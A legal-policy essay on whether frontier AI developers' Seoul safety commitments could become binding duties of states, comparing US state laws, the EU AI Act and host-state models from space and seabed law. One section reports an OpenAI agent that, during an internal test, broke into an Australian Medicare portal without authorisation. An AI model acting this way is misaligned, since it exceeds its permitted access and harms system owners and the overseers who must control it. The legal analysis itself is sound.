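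The standard wording of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Many environmental treaties contain a version of the principle. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively ruled that precaution was a general rule. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked the principle to the due diligence that states owe when they sponsor mining companies. The chamber also saw a "trend" towards making the principle customary law, which implies that it was not customary law yet.

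The climate opinion gave the precautionary principle more weight, but less than the argument requires. The Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules, including due diligence, and kept it separate from the customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. On this approach, precaution can make an existing duty stricter but cannot create one.

Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires action or only permits it. On the weaker view, a government could use the principle to defend restrictions on a risky AI product against a trade complaint, but would break no rule by doing nothing. On the strongest view, developers would have to prove that their models were safe before releasing them. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, since developers hold most of the information, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In Pulp Mills,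 the Court declined to shift the burden of proof in this way.

Critics of precautionary AI rules object that the rules would sacrifice known benefits to guard against speculative harm. Druzin and his co-authors respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and well-known critic of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good policy argument, but it does not show that states have accepted precaution against AI as law.

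The fourth premise, which places precaution inside the right to life, has a similar gap. General Comment 36 endorses precaution when it discusses environmental damage and climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also tied precaution to environmental damage. The European Court used it in a case about industrial pollution in Romania and found a breach of the right to private and family life. Extending these rulings to AI is a reasonable proposal, but no human rights body has yet done so.

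#### Whether the duty reaches people abroad

A dangerous model could kill people far from the country where the developer built it. In 2017 the Inter-American Court said that states can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on their territory or under their control. The European Court has been more cautious. In 2024 it held that young people in Portugal could not bring a climate case against 32 other European countries, because they were not under those countries' jurisdiction.

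Neither court can rule against the United States or China, the two main home countries of AI developers. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but has long maintained that it owes duties under the covenant only to people who are both on its territory and under its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life also binds every state as customary law. Even if so, the customary right would not necessarily include a duty to protect foreigners from a private company's future products. The no-harm duty from Trail Smelter avoids this problem because a state owes it directly to other states.

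#### What a state would have to do

If all four premises hold, states would have to assess the risks of AI and adopt laws and administrative systems that provide effective protection. In cases about dangerous activities, the European Court has said that such rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. The Court also leaves governments considerable freedom to choose their means. Druzin and his co-authors leave the specific form of AI regulation to further research.

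This falls well short of the Seoul text. A government could comply in good faith without requiring public safety frameworks, setting thresholds for severe risk or stopping a developer that exceeded its own thresholds. It could also argue that its existing laws were enough. Only a new text could settle these questions, so converting the commitments would create new obligations on these points. Even a non-binding text might have some effect, because under the climate opinion due diligence includes taking account of relevant international standards. If states agreed on AI standards in a resolution, other governments could cite them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

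### The Medicare portal

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a real case to which these rules can be applied. During an internal test, OpenAI asked one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read non-public files and created a small test file. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend".

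Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the sequence below from documents the government later gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
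| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public |

TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August, probably because of the time difference, and counts 84 days from access to notification. OpenAI knew about the breach for about four weeks before Australia did.

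The agent's act is almost certainly not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company and was running its own test. Nothing made public suggests that the American government ordered the test, controlled it or approved of the result afterwards. The agent broke in without a human telling it to, but this doesn't change the analysis, because a program has no separate standing in international law and its conduct would count as OpenAI's.

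A claim that the United States failed to exercise due diligence would also be weak. Australia would first have to show that the duty covers computer intrusions by private companies. UN experts recommended in 2015 that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts online, but they called this a voluntary norm. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a binding rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

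Even if the duty applies, the facts do not fit it well. Trail Smelter required serious injury, but the portal held aggregate statistics, and there is no sign so far that the agent reached personal data. Corfu Channel required knowledge, and there is no public evidence that American officials knew of the breach before OpenAI told Australia. The delay between August and September was OpenAI's. (Duties to report such incidents come up again under state reporting.) International law does not settle whether a careful government would have supervised OpenAI's internal tests, because there is no agreed standard for such tests. The argument from the right to life does not help either, since the breach threatened nobody's life.

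Cyprus Mail reported that the Medicare case followed several other recent breaches by AI agents. If a similar breach happened today, a government that had taken no measures since then would find it harder to say it could not have known of the danger.

Australia has focused on the company and on its own defences. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. A taskforce is reviewing whether Australian law can deal with autonomous acts by AI models, and the government has considered referring the case to the federal police, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). If Australia accused the United States, it would probably have to use diplomacy. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's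 jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the Court could hear the case only if Washington agreed or a treaty between the two countries covered the dispute.

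## National laws that already require safety frameworks

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have already turned parts of the Seoul commitments into law. All five require developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks. The three American laws also require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Like the Seoul text, all five laws largely leave each company to decide how much risk is too much.

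The laws identify powerful models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American and South Korean laws start at 10^26 operations and the EU's strictest rules at 10^25, a tenth of that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The real numbers are probably higher, because many developers keep their training compute secret. Analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

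| Law | Who is covered | Start date | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 operations, or others the Commission designates | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
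| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
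| South Korea AI Basic Act | Models above 10^26 that meet further criteria | 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year | None in the Act | None required | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so the state made the practice compulsory (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

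A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and use of outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

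The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

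Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

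The duty to report incidents is narrow. An event generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Based on what is publicly known, the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would not qualify, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped Australia either.

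California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. This is the law's main advance on the Seoul text, but the maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level and adopted California's revenue threshold. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator, which can make further rules.

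Illinois went further when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and requires that they see unredacted versions of what it publishes. Auditors check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. They do not have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, and the state may receive only a redacted version of the audit report.

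### Whether Congress will override the states

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, mostly without legislation. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has that power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

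Political pressure has worked better, at least in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, with the same compute threshold as California's. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act's requirements include risk-management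 frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. In return, the act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in much the same areas.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text has not appeared, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

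The disagreement is partly about how quickly rules need to change. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said of the three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, wanted a consistent national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

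The US government can also restrict models through export controls. CSIS reports that in June 2026 it used them to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The same month, the president created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Safety frameworks appear in the Code of Practice of July 2025 but not in the Act. The Code is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it with companies and others. A developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act, while one that does not sign must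 show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company writes a framework, defines its own risk tiers and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to Seoul paragraph IV. The company gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but has to publish only a summary, and only if this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation, which the American laws do not. It requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified ones. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade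 their own homework".

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. If its tests raise serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures are "requests" under the Act, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Developers that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

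### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks over a model's whole life, and to report the results to the science ministry. Developers don't have to publish a framework or set a threshold for stopping. To fall under these rules, a model must meet criteria beyond compute, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation" and will generally not investigate or fine companies during 2026 unless there is serious harm, such as loss of life.

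China appears to have no law that requires developers to publish a safety framework or set thresholds for catastrophic risk. But since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese authorities can therefore block a chatbot's launch, which California's authorities cannot do. The assessments focus on unlawful content, data and discrimination, and the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A government-backed framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance.

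Britain has no law on frontier developers either. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The government was preparing a bill in December 2024, when *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) urged it to act while few other countries had rules. Two years later, Parliament has not passed a bill.

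### Which Seoul promises became law

| Seoul paragraph | EU Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Required | Required through the framework; large developers publish summaries | Required |
| II. Set thresholds | Company sets its own under the Code | Company sets its own | Not required |
| III. Keep risks within thresholds | Mitigation and security required | Company must follow the safeguards in its framework | Mitigation required, without thresholds |
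| IV. Hold back a model if risks stay too high | Promised under the Code; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable only if the company's framework includes it | No specific duty |
| V. Keep investing in risk management | Regular updates, but no general duty to invest | Yearly review, but no duty to invest | No specific duty |
| VI. Follow the framework and assign staff | Promised under the Code | Required, with penalties | Risk-management system required |
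| VII. Publish | Summary at most; full framework goes to the AI Office | Required, with redactions | Report to the ministry only |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Outside evaluation promised, with exceptions | Explanation required; Illinois adds audits | Not required |

The American laws are strongest on paragraphs VI and VII, where they turn a promise to publish and follow a framework into a legal duty. They are weaker on paragraph VII's commitment to share with trusted actors what companies keep from the public. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. Developers must keep the originals for five years, but no agency has a general right to see them. No law fully covers paragraph V, perhaps because a regulator would struggle to say how much investment is enough.

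Existing laws do less to enforce the promise to hold back a dangerous model. If the imaginary developer releases a model above its own biological weapons threshold, the consequences under California's law depend on its framework. If the framework says that the developer will not release such a model, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework allows a release when competitors are equally careless, the developer has not broken the law. The developer could also change the framework just before the release and publish the change up to 30 days later.

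SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law did not prevent this, because a company that changes its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, as Anthropic did. The pledge may never have been enforceable in California anyway, because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with SB 53 and treated its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

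Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks allowed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed the prohibition before its law took effect. CSIS finds that the most demanding American frontier bills have failed, while those that mirror industry practice have become law. New York's current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still contains one ban on developing or deploying a frontier model, which applies to large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts or paid their share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule.

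Only the EU gives a public authority the power to take a model off the market because of its systemic risk. But neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The compute thresholds determine which models the laws cover, and California's figure of 50 deaths determines which risks a framework must address, but neither sets a point at which a developer must stop.

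### Where a developer is based and where it sells

A law can apply to a company because the company builds its models in a place or because it offers them to customers there. The government where a company builds its models can search its offices, question its staff and halt its training, even for a model the company never sells. A government that controls only access to its market can regulate companies based anywhere in the world, but it has little power over a company that leaves that market, and it usually acts only once a model is on sale.

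The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign developers of these models must normally appoint a representative in the EU. South Korea requires foreign AI companies without an office there to appoint a local representative if they have, for example, a million daily users in the country. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it can apply because of where a model is developed or where it is used.

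California's law does not define its geographic scope. Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside the state. Crowell & Moring argues that each of the three state laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which would include every major developer in the world. Under a constitutional doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause, courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate trade. New York's explicit geographic limit may make its law easier to defend, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

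Even a law with worldwide reach is hard to enforce abroad. International law often lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has effects at home, but the state cannot send inspectors into another country without that country's consent. New York could sue a Chinese developer whose model people use in Manhattan, but could not make it open its Beijing laboratory to inspectors. If the European Commission removed an American model from the European market, the company could still train it in Texas and sell it in Brazil. Caputo and colleagues therefore advised Britain to rely on foreign regulators' assurances where these were credible, and to keep direct powers over foreign systems for emergencies.

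### What an international duty would add

An international duty would fill gaps in the coverage of national laws. Six of the twenty Seoul signatories have their headquarters in China, the United Arab Emirates or Canada, which appear to have no comparable law. Rules in foreign markets may apply to some of these companies, but no authority at home requires them to have a safety framework. A treaty could oblige their governments, if they joined, to impose that requirement. It could also cover Britain, where Google DeepMind does much of its research, and countries where frontier developers emerge later.

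The other gain is that governments would owe the duty to each other. Today only California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53 for breaking its safety framework. Australia could not sue under that law, even if a model from California harmed Australians. California could repeal the law, or Congress could override it without replacing it, and neither act would break an international agreement on AI.

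If the United States joined a treaty that required such laws, it could comply through a federal act or by relying on the states. Either way, it would be responsible for compliance, because under international law a country cannot use its internal division of powers as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The other parties could complain if Congress later overrode the state laws without replacing them. They could object that a developer had set its threshold too high only if the treaty, unlike the state laws, limited the thresholds a company may choose.

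## A duty on host states to require safety frameworks

The most direct way for states to turn the Seoul commitments into obligations would be to agree that each government will require safety frameworks from its own frontier developers. A treaty could impose this duty, or a General Assembly resolution could recommend it. Either text would have to define which developers are a government's own, because a company can register in one country, run its business from a second and train its models in a third.

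### Which state is the host

A host state is a state that is responsible for a frontier developer because of a link between them. The Seoul text uses the location of the developer's headquarters as that link. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also considers systems that a company trains on a state's territory. Negotiators could choose from four links.

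| Link | Host state | What its government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Where the company is on the official register | Fine the company or strike it off | A company can register where it has no staff |
| Headquarters and control | Where senior managers, or those of a parent company, take decisions | Question managers, demand documents, order a halt | Parent and subsidiary may be in different states |
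| Place of training | Where staff build the model and direct its training | Inspect offices, question engineers | Teams may work in several countries |
| Location of the computers | Where the data centres stand | Check usage records, cut off computing power | A developer can rent computers in several states |

A company's place of incorporation is easy to check but may have little to do with where its staff work. MiniMax, a Seoul signatory, runs its business from Shanghai, but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory. If the duty fell on the state of incorporation, Britain would have to regulate MiniMax, provided it extended the agreement to the territory. China would have no obligation to do so, even though its officials can visit the company's offices.

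A developer's host state could be defined as the country where it is headquartered or controlled, since that is where people decide whether to train or release a model. The government there can summon those people and punish them if they lie, and moving them abroad is harder than registering the company in another country. Defining the host state by where a model is trained would often identify the same country, but a large developer may have engineers on three continents working on one model.

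The computers are the hardest part of AI development to hide. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. A government that has only a data centre on its territory can stop the training, but it is badly placed to judge a safety framework because it may know nothing about the thresholds or test results of the company using the data centre.

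The best definition is probably headquarters and control, with a smaller supporting duty for the state where the computers are. It could read:

> *Illustrative definition.* The host state of a frontier AI developer is the state from which its senior managers direct the development of its models. If a company in another state controls the developer, both states are host states. A state with data centres on its territory shall forbid their operators to train a frontier model for a developer that no host state regulates.

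Six states host the headquarters of the Seoul signatories. The count below combines the UK government's original list with the four companies MLex reported in February 2025. The last column uses METR's list of published frameworks.

| Headquarters | Signatories | With a framework in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
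| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** |

The duty would make the most immediate difference in China, where none of the three signatories had published a framework. It would also cover developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some signatories, however, may no longer develop frontier models. Inflection AI, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. A state whose only developer fell behind the frontier would still owe the duty but would have no developer to regulate.

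### Testing the definition

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company, Alphabet, is in California, so Britain and the United States are both host states under the illustrative definition. Britain can inspect the London laboratory and question its researchers, while the United States has jurisdiction over the executives who control the budget and the products. Each government may leave the work to the other. To prevent this, the two could agree on a lead regulator, and the other government would remain answerable if the lead did nothing.

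A developer may also train its model in a country where it has no headquarters. In 2023 a company in Abu Dhabi's G42 group released Jais, an Arabic and English model that it and its partners had trained on a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California. Jais was far behind the frontier, but a more dangerous model could be trained in the same way. The United Arab Emirates would then have to require and supervise the developer's safety framework. The United States would only have to make the data centre's operator check that the Emirates did so. If the Emirates had not joined the agreement, the operator would have to refuse the customer.

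The host state is harder to identify for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. China would be the host state for the original, and the United States would be the host state for the new version only if Perplexity's changes made the company a frontier developer. One possible test comes from the European Commission's guidelines, under which a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

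That test would miss people who remove a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little computing. The original host state also cannot recall copies that are already on computers around the world. Its duty therefore has to apply before release, by requiring developers to assess what a model could do after strangers have removed its safeguards. A framework that covers only the published version of an open-weight model would leave out much of the risk.

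Finally, a company can move to another country. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Observers linked the move to American investment and technology rather than to safety rules. A laboratory with a few hundred staff could also move to escape a strict regulator. An agreement could keep the old host state responsible for existing models until another party takes over, and data centres in the states that have joined would have to refuse to serve a company whose new home had no rules. But if the new host state stayed outside the agreement and had enough computers of its own, the definition alone would achieve little, and other states would need some way to put pressure on its government.

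### What space, the seabed and Europe's AI treaty lend

Governments have accepted duties to supervise private companies before, and the strongest is in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but their activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". All six states in the count above have joined the treaty.

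For AI, authorisation would mean that a developer needed permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Continuing supervision matters because users often discover what a model can do only after its release. Belfield suggests a gradual path to authorisation, in which companies would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval before the run, as is already required for rocket launches.

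Article VI also makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. Many lawyers read this as an exception to the normal rules of attribution, so that a state answers for a company's breach of the treaty even if it supervised the company carefully. An equivalent rule for AI would make the United States answerable for OpenAI's conduct as if that conduct were its own. Governments accepted the space rule in 1967, when few companies operated in space, but they would probably resist a similar rule for an industry that already has hundreds of millions of users.

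The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state or specify what it must check, and national laws have filled the gap. Rocket Lab, which has its headquarters in California and launches rockets from New Zealand, needs permission from both governments. In January 2018 another American company, Swarm Technologies, put four small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. Its home state could punish it for going abroad only once the satellites were in orbit, and the company later paid $900,000 to settle the case.

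The rules on deep-seabed mining fit AI better because they do not make the state answer for everything a company does. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that it could not pay for serious damage. At Nauru's prompting, the Authority asked the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states are responsible for.

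In its 2011 advisory opinion, the chamber said that sponsoring states must exercise due diligence to make their companies comply. A state needs laws, administrative measures and active supervision, not just a contract with the company, and its environmental rules may not be weaker than the Authority's. The standard of diligence can be stricter for riskier activities and can become stricter as knowledge improves. A state that has done all this is not liable for damage its company causes.

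The chamber also held that rich and poor sponsors generally owe the same duties. Otherwise companies might seek out lenient sponsors "of convenience", as shipowners do with flags. An AI agreement would need the same rule to deal with laboratories that move to more lenient states.

The Law of the Sea Convention requires both states to sponsor a company that has the nationality of one and is effectively controlled by the other or its nationals. The rule has been weak in practice. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns the mining company that Nauru sponsors, but Canada does not sponsor it. An AI agreement should therefore define control to include ownership and the power to direct decisions.

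A second weakness of the seabed rules is that a large state outside the system can bypass them. In April 2025 an American subsidiary of The Metals Company asked the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine the international seabed under US law. An AI developer could avoid its duties even more easily, because the convention at least requires miners to get the Authority's permission, while no international body has to approve an AI model.

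The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which is open to states outside Europe. Under Article 3, governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, governments must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles directly to the companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". They announce their choice in a declaration, which they can change at any time. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links this treatment of public authorities and private companies to the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe.

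The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Because the EU's duty depends on activity in its market, it might not cover a developer with offices in Paris that offered its model only outside the EU.

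A similar choice could attract states that dislike detailed regulation to an agreement on frontier AI. But a government could then claim that voluntary pledges were "appropriate measures", and turning the pledges into a state obligation would have changed nothing. The European treaty also exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would not cover much of the Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model. The research exemption does not apply to tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a test like the one that led to the Medicare breach might still be covered.

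The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Canada, but China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had not signed. The only ratification was the EU's, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those are still needed.

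### What the duty would contain

A state could comply with a vague duty by passing a vague law. The agreement would therefore need to specify what the law must do. A draft could combine the supervision in the space treaty with the due diligence that sponsors of seabed mining owe:

> *Illustrative article.*
>
> 1. Each host state shall require by law that its frontier AI developers write, publish and follow a safety framework.
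> 2. It shall appoint a competent authority with enough independence, staff and money to supervise these developers.
> 3. The authority shall have the power to obtain test results and internal documents and to examine models.
> 4. The law shall set penalties that deter violations and shall allow the authority to suspend the development or deployment of a model.
> 5. Frameworks shall contain at least what the latest version of the parties' technical standard requires.

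The first paragraph leaves the method to each country. A government could, for example, license developers or make them liable for breaking their frameworks.

A competent authority is the public body in charge of applying a law. It would need engineers who can tell whether a company has tested a model properly, and such engineers are scarce and expensive. A host state with only one developer might save money by sharing an authority with its neighbours. The authority would also need to be independent of the parts of government that promote the AI industry, especially where the state owns the developer, as Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute.

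The power to obtain information goes beyond published documents. Belfield describes four kinds of information that companies could give governments:

- plans for a frontier training run, before it starts
- their physical security and cybersecurity
- their large data centres and any large computing jobs for foreign customers
- the results of safety tests

Inspectors could check some of this without seeing the company's work. In one proposal that Belfield cites, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly selected chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about its content.

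Penalties need to reflect the size of the company, unlike California's fixed maximum. The authority's power to suspend a model matters more, since a company may be willing to pay a fine but cannot sell a suspended model. Suspending a model during training would also address risks that arise before release, such as theft of the weights.

Under the fifth paragraph, the agreement leaves the contents of a framework to a separate technical standard, which the parties could revise without renegotiating the agreement. The standard might require each framework to include thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, a timetable for tests and conditions for halting development. It could also specify what those thresholds are, but governments would find that much harder to agree on.

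### Requiring a framework and judging it

A duty to require a framework is much weaker than a duty to ensure that the framework is good. Canada, South Korea and the United States could meet the weaker duty by pointing to the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, even though METR found no capability thresholds in them.

Suppose a developer sets its biological threshold so high that a model would have to design a new pandemic virus without help to reach it. The host state has a law requiring safety frameworks, the company has published one, and the authority has confirmed that the company follows it. The state and the company have both complied if the state only had to require a framework, but a duty to ensure that the framework was good would also have required the authority to reject the threshold.

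Ensuring the quality of safety frameworks requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither the science nor existing laws provide an agreed answer. A government that approves a risk threshold also shares the blame if the threshold is wrong, which could make it either very cautious or reluctant to look closely. A strict duty to "ensure" quality would also make the state responsible for the result.

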